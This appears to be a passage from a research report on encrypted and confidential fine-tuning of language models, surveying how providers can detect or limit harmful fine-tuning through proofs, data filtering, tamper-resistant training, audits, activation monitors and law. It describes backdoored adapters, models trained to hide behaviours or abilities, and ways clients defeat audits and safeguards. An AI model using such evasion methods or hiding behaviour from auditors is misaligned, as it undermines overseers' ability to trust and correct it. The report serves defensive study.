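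Newer methods aim to preserve more of the useful learning, sometimes in ways that don't suit encryption. *CSULoRA* (2026) weakens the parts of an update outside the safe directions instead of discarding them, by an amount that depends on their relative size. Under FHE, the server would have to compute ratios of encrypted numbers. According to *ASCENT* (2026), methods of this type generally fix their safe directions before training. This is convenient under FHE because the server can then read the directions. ASCENT instead recalculates them periodically during training. If it used the encrypted adapter to do so, the directions would be encrypted too, and every projection would multiply one ciphertext by another.

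All of this evidence comes from unencrypted training. The systems in which an FHE server works alone can't yet provide a good test, because they train small classifiers, which have no refusal behavior for fine-tuning to remove.

### Who computes the update

These constraints work only if the provider computes the update. In Zama's interactive design, the client computes it. If a client skipped the projection or left out the safety examples, its messages would look the same to the server. The provider can limit only how many requests it answers.

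With MPC, the provider can require the joint protocol to include the constraints, and comparisons are easier in MPC than under FHE. In VeilTune, the provider also receives the finished adapter, so it can apply Safe LoRA afterwards without encryption. In a TEE, the constraints run at ordinary speed as part of the program both sides approve.

A client that receives a constrained adapter for an open-weight model can continue training it elsewhere without the constraints. The constraints are therefore most useful for a closed model trained under FHE, where the adapter stays on the provider's server.

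### Proving that a hidden update is small

When the client computes the update, the provider can ask it to prove something about the result. The client starts with a commitment, a number that fixes a value without revealing it.

To commit to a value w, the client picks a random r and sends 2ʷ × 3ʳ mod 23. For w = 3 and r = 4, this is 8 × 12 = 96, or 4 mod 23. Because r is random, the provider learns nothing about w from the 4. To change w later, the client would have to know which power of 2 equals 3. That's easy here, since 2⁸ = 256 = 3 mod 23, but infeasible with numbers hundreds of digits long.

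The provider can also add committed values without opening the commitments. A commitment to 4 with r = 1 is 16 × 3 = 48, which is 2 modulo 23. Multiplying this by the earlier commitment to 3, which is 4, gives 8, a commitment to 3 + 4 = 7 with r = 5.

The client can prove that a commitment contains 0 without revealing r. If r = 4, for example, the commitment is 3⁴, which is 12 mod 23.

1. The client picks another random number, 7, and sends 3⁷, which is 2 mod 23.
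2. The provider replies with a random challenge, 5.
3. The client sends 7 + 5 × 4 = 27, reduced to 5 because powers of 3 repeat every 11 steps.
4. The provider checks that 3⁵ equals 2 × 12⁵ mod 23. Both are 13.

The random 7 hides r. If the commitment contained anything but 0, a client that couldn't break the commitment could answer at most one of the 11 possible challenges. Real systems have too many possible challenges for guessing to work.

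The client can use the same tools to prove that an update is small. Suppose the update is (3, −1, 2) and the provider requires its squared norm to be at most 16. The client commits to each entry and its square, and proves that the squares are correct. The provider uses these commitments to calculate a commitment to 16 − 14 = 2. The client then commits to the binary digits of 2, written as 00010, and proves that each is 0 or 1 and that together they represent the hidden number.

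An update of (3, −4, 2) would fail. Its squared norm is 29, so the difference is −13, which wraps around to a number far too large for five binary digits. The client also has to prove that each entry is within a reasonable range, so that the sum of squares can't wrap around too.

### Checking updates in federated learning

Under secure aggregation, one client could send an update a thousand times too large and dominate the shared model. In *RoFL* (2021), each client proves that either the norm or the largest entry of its hidden update is below a limit. If the proof fails, the server discards the update and flags the client as corrupt. *ACORN* (James Bell and colleagues, 2023) supports both limits and can also restrict how many entries are non-zero.

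*EIFFeL* (2021) allows arbitrary checks on hidden updates, not just limits on size. With 100 clients, 10% of them sending poisoned updates, it trained a classifier of handwritten digits that was as accurate as one trained without poisoned updates. Each round took 2.4 seconds. The task is tiny by current standards, so the result is little guide to the overhead for a language model's adapter.

Limits on update size work well when there are many honest clients. If the server averages 100 updates and each has a norm of at most 4, one client can move the average by at most 0.04. With a single client, the update is the entire change to the model, so the limit allows a change of up to 4.

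### Proving facts about the data and the training

HOLMES, which Ian Chang and colleagues presented in 2023, tests the statistical distribution of hidden datasets by combining MPC with zero-knowledge proofs. Organizations that want to train a model together can use it to check the quality of each other's data. It was more than ten times as fast as the alternatives on standard tests. That year, Vasisht Duddu and colleagues also proposed ways for a trainer to show that its data had a property, such as a minimum share of records from women, without revealing the records.

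Other proofs cover the training itself. *VeriLoRA* (2025) proves that an adapter training step ran correctly, including the backward pass and the weight update, while hiding both the data and the weights. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) also proves that the data came from a committed dataset and that training respected quotas, such as a maximum share from one source.

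In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the trainer instead proves what loss the finished model achieves on a set of test texts. The auditor chooses the texts only after the trainer has committed to the weights, so the trainer can't prepare the model for them. The work needed for the proof doesn't depend on how long training took. The paper's comparison includes Kaizen, an earlier system that proves each training step of an image classifier.

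| System | What it proves | Model size (weights) | Time to prove | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | One training step | 10 million | 882 s | 0.13 s |
| VeriLoRA | One adapter step on one example | 3–13 billion | 122–249 s, plus 156–554 s for commitments | 1.9–3.7 s |
| Akgül and colleagues | One adapter step on 2,048 tokens | Not comparable | 17–31 s | Under 0.2 s for the whole run |
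| zkLLMPoT | The loss on one 512-token text | 1.1–1.5 billion | 41–59 s, plus 138–206 s once per model | Under 0.5 s |

The final proofs are about 4–6 MB for Akgül's system and 17–20 MB for zkLLMPoT, while VeriLoRA's commitments are 136–233 MB. For VeriLoRA's smallest model, proving and committing take a total of 278 seconds. If every step took that long, one pass over 1,000 examples would take about 77 hours. Akgül's times are much shorter than VeriLoRA's for what should be similar work, so a provider probably shouldn't rely on them until someone reproduces them.

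Of these systems, zkLLMPoT looks the most useful to a provider, because it could replace some tests of the finished model. Liang and colleagues suggest measuring how likely the model is to give a set of refusals. At the speeds they report, 100 such tests would take between 1.1 and 1.6 hours, or 3.6 hours for a model with 13 billion weights. These are estimates, since they timed each operation separately on synthetic numbers and added up the results. The test also measures the probability the model assigns to text the auditor wrote, whereas Azure's and OpenAI's tests score answers the model generates.

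The client can produce these proofs only if it has the weights, which rules out closed models. A client could also prove that one adapter is safe and then use another, unless the provider hosts the model and checks that it matches the commitment.

### What a valid proof leaves open

The update (3, −1, 2) has the same norm as its opposite, (−3, 1, −2), so a size check that accepts one also accepts the other. If the first made a model more likely to refuse harmful requests, the second would tend to make it less likely to refuse them.

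A proof of training shows that a model came from a particular dataset, but it is just as valid if the dataset is harmful. Quotas depend on labels, so a client could label harmful text as "legal documents" and still meet the quotas. Proofs of origin are more useful when someone the provider trusts, such as a publisher or a hospital's records department, has signed the data. The provider then relies on the signer's judgment, and the proof shows that the client added nothing else.

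Distribution tests tend to miss small amounts of harmful data. Suppose 10 of 1,000 examples are harmful and average 150 tokens, while the rest average 100. The overall average rises to only 100.5 tokens, but ten harmful examples can do serious damage. Liang and colleagues warn against reading their certificate as a broader guarantee of a model's safety.

### Proving the provider's conduct to the client

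*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AFTUNE, which instead guards against a provider that might cheat, by letting the client check that training used the agreed data and settings. During training, the provider saves intermediate results and sends the client their hashes. Afterwards, the client picks blocks of the computation at random, and a TEE repeats them and compares the results.

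If the provider tampered with 100 of 1,000 blocks and the client checks 10, the chance of catching it is about

1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%

Training took 11–36% longer for the two language models Jin's team tested. The provider also had to store 131–304 GB for every 2,048 examples.

AFTUNE doesn't hide the data from the provider or test whether it is harmful. It could still help with training constraints, because a client that agreed to safety examples or a projection might want to know that the provider changed nothing else. The contract would have to list those constraints, or AFTUNE would flag them as tampering.

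### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A backdoor makes a model misbehave on certain inputs while it works normally on the rest. In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed that an attacker can sometimes plant backdoors that no feasible test can detect. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues showed that it is sometimes possible to remove a backdoor without detecting it. They compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

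Their introductory example is a program that adds and subtracts numbers mod n but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute 3 + 4 mod 10, you pick a random number, say 6, and have the program compute 3 + 6 = 9, then 4 − 6 = 8, then 9 + 8 = 7. All three answers are right about 61% of the time (0.85³), so after many repetitions with new random numbers, the most common result is almost certainly correct, even though you never find out which inputs the program gets wrong.

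For models that predict numbers, one of their methods estimates the prediction at a suspicious point by querying the model at two random points on a straight line through it and extrapolating. It repeats this several times and takes the median. An attacker who corrupted the model only near the suspicious point has little influence on the result.

The method needs a model that is accurate on average, which the user can check with a modest number of labeled examples. It also needs the true answers to follow a simple pattern. Goldwasser and colleagues prove their results for answers close to linear functions, polynomials, or a class of yes-or-no functions that includes shallow decision trees, and they assume the inputs follow a known distribution. No one knows of a comparable pattern for the right answers to open-ended prompts, so the method doesn't currently apply to language models.

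Harmful fine-tuning also differs from the attack this defense addresses, in which a dishonest developer supplies a model to a user. A client that deliberately removes a model's safeguards is both the developer and the user, so it has no reason to apply the defense.

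## Which safeguards do not need the training data?

A provider that can't read a client's examples still knows something about the client, chooses which base model to offer, and often decides where the finished model may run. Safeguards can use this knowledge and control, which encryption leaves largely intact, but many of them treat honest and dishonest clients alike.

### Before training

The most drastic control is to refuse new customers, as OpenAI now does while it winds down fine-tuning, and a milder one is to check customers' identities. In April 2025, OpenAI said that developers might have to verify their organization with a government-issued ID to use its most advanced future models, and that each ID could verify only one organization every 90 days. Identity checks make bans harder to evade, but they don't show what someone will do with a model.

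Providers can also reserve some services for the clients they know best. Microsoft, for example, offers fine-tuning of GPT-5 only in a private preview. A provider could limit encrypted fine-tuning to verified organizations and keep everyone else on the ordinary service, where it can read the data. This would disadvantage small, honest clients with no track record.

The provider can ask the customer what the model is for. It can't check the answer against the encrypted data, but it can compare the answer with any later evidence.

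A contract obliges the client to keep to its stated purpose. Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) applies to anyone who downloads or uses the company's weights. It bans many uses, including mass-casualty weapons, malicious code and scams, and forbids removing built-in safeguards to produce banned content. Clients that build products on the models are responsible for their own users. The policy also forbids automating consequential medical decisions without appropriate human oversight. A hospital could probably have a model draft letters for a doctor to check, but not let it choose treatments alone.

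A client planning a crime would still sign a contract that forbids it. The provider can enforce the contract only if it finds evidence of a breach, and encryption makes that evidence scarce.

### What metadata can show

During training, the provider can see how much data arrives, how many jobs a client runs and when, and who pays. This information is most useful for linking accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes campaigns by other AI labs to extract Claude's abilities through large numbers of requests. The campaign it attributes to DeepSeek involved over 150,000 exchanges, from accounts linked by shared payment methods, identical patterns and coordinated timing. IP addresses and request metadata helped Anthropic identify the lab behind each campaign.

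But Anthropic could also read the prompts, so it knew the accounts were targeting tasks such as reasoning and grading. In an encrypted fine-tuning job, the provider might discover that two accounts belong to the same client without learning what the client is training on either one.

Linking accounts is still useful. A provider that runs a hidden content check has to limit how often a client can resubmit its data. If the limit is five attempts, a client with ten unlinked accounts gets 50.

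A provider can also check whether the amount of data fits the client's stated purpose. If a client promises 2,000 medical letters and uploads ten examples, the provider has reason to ask for an explanation. But a dishonest client that expects this check can upload 2,000 examples, so the check mostly catches careless clients.

### Removing dangerous knowledge from the base model

A provider can also limit what fine-tuning can bring out of a model by controlling what the model learns before fine-tuning. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, filtering out text about biology that could help someone build a weapon.

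The stricter filter dropped every document with two or more blocklisted terms, which removed about 8% of the documents in the main training phase. In the less strict version, a small classifier reviewed the blocked documents in the final phase and restored the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

The researchers used expert biology questions as a proxy for dangerous weapons knowledge. They removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, because picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original test. The filtered models did much worse on the remaining questions than an unfiltered one, with no apparent loss of unrelated abilities.

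O'Brien's team then fine-tuned the models on the material that had been filtered out. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, while safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps. Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge, so an honest client wouldn't bring it back by accident.

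This attack used about 600 times as much data as the earlier example of 1,000 texts with 500 tokens each (500,000 tokens). It still cost only about $136, for 17 hours on two H200 GPUs at $4 per GPU-hour. O'Brien and colleagues expect the data to be the greater obstacle, since the dataset they used and its tests had cost over $200,000 to make. A TEE would add little to the 17 hours, but FHE would be an obstacle for now. At FELID's speed, scaled up to a model of this size, the same attack would take about 1,500 years on one GPU.

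A model pretrained on filtered data can still use dangerous information that someone puts in the prompt, and no defense the researchers tried withstood fine-tuning combined with information supplied this way. The provider also has to filter before pretraining, so it can't add this protection to a model it already sells. Some legitimate users, such as infectious disease researchers, may need the missing material. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could give trusted users access to it through a separate database, but the provider would then still need to check identities.

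The largest gap in data filtering is harm that needs no rare knowledge, such as scam emails, harassment or propaganda, which a model can write using what it learned from ordinary text. O'Brien's team tested another group's models, trained on text filtered for toxic and other harmful content, and found that they weren't consistently harder to corrupt than unfiltered ones. The team suspects that filtering can keep a model from learning precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, but not from being willing to do something harmful.

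### Training a model to resist tampering

Developers have also tried to make that refusal behavior permanent. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) introduced a method called TAR, which simulates the attack during training.

1. Start with a model that already has some safeguard, such as refusing harmful requests.
2. Simulate an attacker who fine-tunes the model for several steps.
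3. Measure how unsafe the attacked model has become.
4. Adjust the original weights so that the attack would have worked less well, and repeat with other attacks.

If θ stands for the model's weights, the training minimizes

λ₁ × harm(attack(θ)) + λ₂ × lost ability(θ)

The second term is needed because a model full of random noise would also resist tampering. When harm was measured one way, the model learned to disrupt only the first few steps of an attack, and the attacker then recovered. A different measure fixed this. Tamirisa and colleagues tested the resulting model against up to 26 attacks and reported that it withstood hundreds of steps.

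Later tests were much less favorable. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) ran nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, with 40 settings for each combination. It kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than 10%. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, every model reached at least 0.74. TAR reduced the worst-case score for Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.88 to 0.76, but it also cut the model's knowledge score from about 0.45 to 0.18 before any attack. When Hossain's team applied TAR to three models themselves, it helped slightly on one and not at all on the others.

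In these tests, the attacker has the weights and can choose every setting. A client that only submits encrypted data to a provider has less freedom, because the provider sets the number of steps and the learning rate. Hossain and colleagues also tried a weaker attack, with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful data. Against that attack, a carefully tuned defense called Booster cut harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, though only to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. A provider that can't read the data could still enforce the step limit, but not the limit on harmful data.

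### Testing the finished model

The provider can test the model after training if the provider has readable weights or can read the model's answers to its own test prompts. In a TEE, the approved program can run the tests instead.

*Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes a trial by the Brussels think tank Pour Demain in which the auditor supplies the test, the developer supplies the weights, and only agreed results leave the trusted execution environment (TEE). The TEE made the model GLM-5.1 about 33% slower while the auditor's tools recorded its activations, compared with about 7% slower in normal use. Most of the difference arose because the tools require the processor to send instructions to the GPU one at a time.

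Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) studied how much an auditor can learn beyond the tests that OpenAI and Azure already run. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, an AI agent investigated fine-tuned models and gave each a risk score from 0 to 10. Eight of the models were malicious, with training data that had passed content filters, and five were harmless. The agent audited each model 20 times with each set of tools. The table shows how many audits of malicious models flagged the model at two false positive rates.

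| What the agent could use | Detected at 1% false positives | Detected at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Its own questions to the original and tuned models | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| A benchmark of 330 harmful requests | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| The training examples | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| All tools, including the training examples | 56.2% | 60.1% |

Hiding the training data weakens tests of the model as well as checks on the data. Some malicious models misbehave only on particular kinds of input, and an auditor who can't see the training examples has to guess which kinds to test.

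In the earlier illustration, with 10 harmful jobs among 10,000, the benchmark alone would catch about two of the harmful jobs and flag about 100 harmless ones. This estimate is pessimistic in some ways, since Egler and colleagues chose attacks that are hard to detect and didn't report results for using the questions and the benchmark together without the data. The false positive rates are also rough, because they come from only 100 audits of harmless models, so a single audit changes the rate by 1 percentage point.

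### Comparing the model before and after

An auditor who can read a model's weights can examine its activations as well as question it. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares the original and tuned models by running both on the same unrelated web text and averaging the difference between their activations at the first five tokens. For a model trained on risky financial advice, this difference translated into the words "stocks", "investments" and "high". An AI agent given this information identified the broad aim of the training more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models. However, mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the trace.

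Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained an adapter that, when added to a fine-tuned model, makes the model describe what it has learned. They first fine-tuned hundreds of copies of a base model to have known habits, then trained one adapter to make all of them report those habits. On 56 models trained to hide a worrying behavior, at least one of ten guesses by an agent using the adapter was right 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. On nine models corrupted by harmful fine-tuning on disguised data, at least one of five guesses was right 57.8% of the time.

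Those two figures don't come with a false positive rate on harmless models, so a provider can't tell how many honest clients the method would wrongly flag. A test for models that hide their abilities gives some idea of how often such errors occur. The adapter reported this behavior in 33.0% of answers from two models that hid their abilities, but also in 15.8% of answers from models that misbehaved in other ways.

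Other methods read the weights without running the model. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) reduced each adapter to 20 numbers and separated backdoored adapters from harmless ones with 100% accuracy on three small models. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026) applies a similar idea to adapters that make image models produce child sexual abuse material, so the auditor doesn't have to generate any images.

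Perfect scores like these may not carry over to new cases. The classifier in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (Paul, 2026) also separated harmful adapters from healthy ones perfectly, in a test set of 11. But when Paul tried it on harmful adapters made by a different method, it rated every one as healthier than the harmful adapters made by the original method. The new adapters were too damaged to write coherent text, so this test was slightly unfair. A provider that runs the training can calibrate for the method it used, but it doesn't know which method produced an adapter that a client uploads.

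A client that controls the weights can also prepare for the audit. *Symmetry Defeats Auditing* (2026) reports that such a client can reduce an introspection adapter's detection rate from 100% to between 0% and 20%. A provider should therefore trust these audits more when it trained the model itself.

All these methods recover information about data that the client wanted to hide. In *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes*, Rane (2026) tried to identify whether an adapter was trained on medical text, code, mathematics, non-English text or stories. A classifier identified the type of data correctly 64% of the time using the model's answers to neutral prompts such as "Describe your morning routine", 61% using activations and 42% using weights. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. A provider could use this to check a client's stated purpose, but not very reliably. Using the answers,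 the classifier recognized six of eight medical adapters, so a provider that relied on it might wrongly accuse one in four honest hospitals. The study also covered only 36 adapters of one very small model.

It does little harm for the provider to learn that a hospital trained on medical text. Activation differences are more sensitive, because adding them to the model's activations can make it produce text much like the training data. The client should therefore know which tests the provider will run, and would be safer if those tests ran in a TEE that released only the outcome.

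### Watching later use

A model that passes its tests may still misbehave when the client gives it a particular input. A provider that can read later prompts and answers does not have to guess that input, because the client eventually sends it.

*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) uses the adapter itself to decide what to monitor. Fine-tuning changes a layer's weights by ΔW, which for an adapter is UD. The method finds the directions in which ΔW changes the layer's output most, then records the normal range of the model's activations along each one. It flags any prompt whose activations fall outside a recorded range.

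In tests on backdoored models, this method caught 93% to 100% of the prompts that used the backdoor, with under 1% false positives. It did less well on models trained to forget certain topics, detecting 36% to 95% of questions about those topics.

The monitor needs enough ordinary traffic to establish the normal range along each direction. The nth harmless prompt has a 1 in n chance of setting a new maximum along a given direction, and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the false positive rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. Zhong and Raghunathan watch 40 directions per layer, or 1,280 in a 32-layer model, so this bound falls below 1% only after about 256,000 prompts. The actual rate may fall much sooner, but a new client with little traffic would probably cause more false positives.

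Because the monitor needs readable activations, it could run in a TEE but not under FHE.

### Controlling release

The provider can refuse to export weights, or to host an adapter that hasn't passed a safety test. For a closed model, refusing to host is usually enough, because an adapter is useless without its base model. Refusing to host is also one of the few controls that still work under FHE. The provider could refuse to answer the client's prompts until the client decrypts the test results and proves that it decrypted them correctly.

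Release controls do much less for open-weight models. Redwood Research's *The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control* lists downloading adapters among Tinker's functions. Thinking Machines Lab could stop customers from doing this, but that would achieve little for its own model, Inkling, whose full weights are public according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026).

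### A hospital and a malicious client

Suppose a hospital wants a closed model to draft discharge letters and uploads 2,000 encrypted examples. On the same day, a company that claims to make medical software uploads 2,000 encrypted examples of the same length, but its examples teach the model to comply with harmful requests.

| Stage | Hospital | Malicious client | Can the provider tell them apart? |
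|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check | In a public register | New company with no history | Often |
| Contract | Signs | Signs | No, without evidence of a breach |
| Metadata | 2,000 examples | 2,000 examples | Only if something links the company to a banned account |
| Filtered base model | Loses little | Can't easily recover the missing knowledge | No, but it limits some of the harm |
| Test of the finished model | Refuses most harmful requests | Complies with many, perhaps only on special inputs | Sometimes, if it can read the answers |
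| Later use | Patient letters | Harmful requests | Often, if it or a program in a TEE can read them |

Under FHE with the server working alone, the provider can use only the identity check and the metadata unless the client agrees to decrypt test results. In a TEE, the safeguards in the last two rows can also work, and the hospital's letters stay hidden from the provider's staff.

If identity checks turned away 80 of 100 malicious clients (an invented figure) and the benchmark caught 19.4% of the remaining 20, the rate in Egler's experiments, about 16 would still get a working model. Cruder attacks would fail the benchmark more often. The provider depends on monitoring to catch the clients who pass both checks.

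The hospital's model might also fail the test, because harmless training can weaken safeguards by accident. The provider can't tell intent from a failed test, but it can refuse to host either model until that model passes. The hospital can then retrain with added safety examples.

If the malicious client has stolen the hospital's credentials, it passes the identity check, and its metadata may look normal. The provider then can't tell the client from the hospital until it tests the model or monitors the model's use. Under FHE, the provider may never be able to tell them apart.

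## Should a provider be able to read fine-tuning data?

Encryption that stops a provider from reading a hospital's letters also stops it from reading a malicious client's examples, and people disagree about whether the privacy is worth that risk. Most of their arguments are about private messages, photos and chatbot conversations, so some apply to fine-tuning better than others.

### The case against access

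*Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) gives perhaps the fullest case against scanning private data. Its 14 authors include Ronald Rivest, who helped propose computing on encrypted data in 1978. The paper responds to client-side scanning, in which a device checks its owner's files before encrypting them. Apple had just proposed such a system.

Their main worry is that a system that finds images of child abuse could also be used to search for other things, and they argue that only policy decisions prevent this. A court might order that the system also block intimate images shared without consent, and copyright owners might then sue to have their material blocked. Apple's plan covered only abuse images, but the European Union had already included terrorism and organized crime in its plans, and a draft UK law covered some legal speech.

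Outsiders can also demand any data a provider can read. In May 2025, a US court ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted, as Axios' *OpenAI weighs encryption for temporary chats* (2025) reported. The New York Times, which is suing OpenAI over copyright, first demanded 1.4 billion conversations and later 20 million, according to OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025).

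OpenAI said the preservation order did not affect business customers with zero data retention, because it does not store their data. Fine-tuning clients can't get that protection, because OpenAI lists fine-tuning jobs as ineligible for zero data retention and stores the data until the client deletes it.

A provider can also change its rules. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic began keeping prompts and answers for 30 days on its most capable models, even for customers who had arranged for it to keep nothing. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on secret questions, declined to run its verified tests on one of those models, Claude Fable 5.

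Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes the company's precautions against careless or curious staff. Only a small group of approved reviewers can read flagged conversations, and they can't alter the log that records each access. These precautions don't protect against court orders or later changes of policy.

Supporters of access can accept much of this and still want to check fine-tuning data, because Abelson and colleagues limit their argument to private spaces, such as a phone or an encrypted messenger. They treat a server differently if customers agreed to scanning when they signed up. Their test is whether a system is meant to be private, not which hardware it runs on. By that standard, an ordinary fine-tuning service is not a private space, but Silo probably is, because it promises that nobody else can read the data.

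A fine-tuning provider also has more responsibility for the outcome than a messaging company does, because it uses the client's data to change a model and often runs that model. A messaging company only delivers what its users write.

### The case for access

Anthropic expected its retention rule to be unpopular but called it "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests", in a risk report quoted in the Axios article *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one gets through. OpenAI's head of product policy, Aleah Houze, described someone who asks about weaknesses in a company's software and later, in a separate conversation, about remote access. Either conversation on its own could be ordinary security work.

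The same reasoning applies to fine-tuning. A provider that checks each file and then discards it can't compare it with the client's next file or re-examine it if the finished model misbehaves.

Child protection is another reason for access, because the aim is partly to find offenders. According to OpenAI's *Introducing the Child Safety Blueprint*, the company reports attempts to upload abuse material and works with police and the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearinghouse for such reports. A hidden check that dropped an illegal image from training without alerting the provider would keep the image out of the model but leave the provider with nothing to report.

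Anthropic then weakened its case for reading the data itself by showing that it was willing to do without its staff's access and, for a while, without retention. Within about two weeks of the risk report, Sholto Douglas, a member of its technical staff, appeared to confirm the plan for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, The Stack reported. The plan leaves storage and human review to the customer. Until it was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and its successor with zero retention, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*.

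A fine-tuning alert might go straight to the suspect, so the case for letting a provider's staff see flagged material is stronger for fine-tuning than for the business prompts Anthropic had in mind.

### Checks that run where nobody can read

OpenAI has argued that it can encrypt conversations and still detect misuse. In November 2025, it announced plans for client-side encryption in ChatGPT, which would make conversations "inaccessible to anyone else, even OpenAI". Fully automated systems would look for safety problems. Only serious misuse and critical risks, such as threats to someone's life or plans to harm others, might go to a small, carefully vetted team of human reviewers.

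These two promises partly conflict. If a reviewer can read a flagged message, some part of the system must be able to release it, so privacy depends on how narrow the release rule is and who can change it.

OpenAI's business version, Private Safety Processing, began rolling out on September 22, 2026, according to Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*. When a classifier flags an exchange or a sampling rule selects it, the system encrypts the exchange and keeps it in the customer's own storage for 30 days. OpenAI retains an index but no copy. If the customer also manages its own keys, OpenAI can't decrypt the record with its key alone. The system doesn't cover consumer ChatGPT plans.

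Gloria Z makes a more general argument for checks of this kind on the governance site of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, though the post doesn't necessarily reflect MIRI's views. Gloria Z rejects the idea that people must accept surveillance as a "freedom tax" in return for safety. Rules can govern how a system handles data, for example by requiring every request to pass through a safety filter inside a TEE. An outside auditor could then review the code and check the attestations without seeing anyone's data. Auditors could use the same method to verify that a government wasn't misusing AI for surveillance. Gloria Z considers the hardware the biggest problem, because outsiders can't inspect how manufacturers design and make the chips.

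The DeepLearning.AI article objects that a company's systems can still see data that its employees can't, because software the company wrote has to decrypt and read it. When the article appeared, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had published the criteria its software uses or an independent audit of its design. OpenAI has since published a technical paper.

A deeper objection is that private monitoring makes wider surveillance easier. Abelson and colleagues write that "once capabilities are built, reasons will be found to make use of them." Human review is expensive; they note that Facebook alone had 15,000 moderators and that critics wanted twice as many. Software can scan everything at much lower cost, and the assurance that nobody reads the data makes each new use easier to defend. A government that wanted to search for a new topic would need an updated classifier rather than thousands of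 new staff.

A TEE addresses part of this objection. Abelson and colleagues complain that phone operating systems are too opaque for users to verify what a scanner targets. With a TEE, a client can inspect an openly published enclave program before releasing any data. This lets the client see a change coming, but doesn't give the client the power to stop it.

### What the law requires

None of the main EU and US rules discussed here requires a provider to read its clients' fine-tuning data.

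The EU AI Act uses "provider" to mean whoever develops a model and puts it on the market. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a client that fine-tunes a general-purpose model becomes a provider only if the fine-tuning takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Even then, it usually has to document only its own changes and the new training data. But if the original was one of the most powerful models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk, the client takes on all the safety duties for such models, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

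Few clients will come close to this threshold. A model counts as general-purpose from roughly 10²³ operations of training, a third of which is 3.3 × 10²². Training takes about six operations per weight per token, so fine-tuning a 70-billion-weight model on 500,000 tokens takes

6 × 70,000,000,000 × 500,000 = 2.1 × 10¹⁷

operations, about 160,000 times too few.

The company that made a systemic-risk model must test it, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The FAQ doesn't list inspecting customers' data among these duties, which the Commission has been able to enforce with fines since August 2, 2026. The guidelines the FAQ summarizes aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation.

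The EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The bans took effect on December 2, according to the law firm Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). They also cover systems that lack reasonable safeguards against generating such material, taking foreseeable misuse into account (European Audiovisual Observatory, 2026).

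Fine-tuning an image model to remove its safeguards is surely foreseeable. A company that hosts such models without seeing the training data would therefore be wise to test the models or filter their output. How the bans apply to a company that only hosts a customer's adapter is still untested.

Section 2258A of the US federal criminal code requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material to NCMEC once they actually know about it. It expressly does not require them to monitor users or search for the material. If Congress did require searches, defendants could argue that the company had searched their files for the government without a warrant. A 2024 amendment raised the maximum fine to $850,000 for a large company's first deliberate failure to report.

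OpenAI therefore has to report what it finds, but it isn't required to look. It scans images and files that customers submit with their prompts, using tools that include a classifier from the child-safety organization Thorn and blocklists from the UK's Internet Watch Foundation. A provider that can't read any data will rarely learn of anything it must report, so the law does not penalize it for using encryption. A provider's duty is less clear if a hidden check flags a file as suspect without revealing what the file shows.

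The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), lists encryption as a suitable safeguard. After a breach, a company usually doesn't have to notify the people affected if encryption made the data unreadable to the intruder.

The strongest legal push toward encryption in use comes from the rules on sending personal data abroad. In 2021, the European Data Protection Board could find no effective technical protection for transfers to a cloud company that needs the data in readable form, if the authorities in its country have excessive powers to obtain data. But the Board accepted splitting data between processors in different countries, as in secure multi-party computation, under certain conditions.

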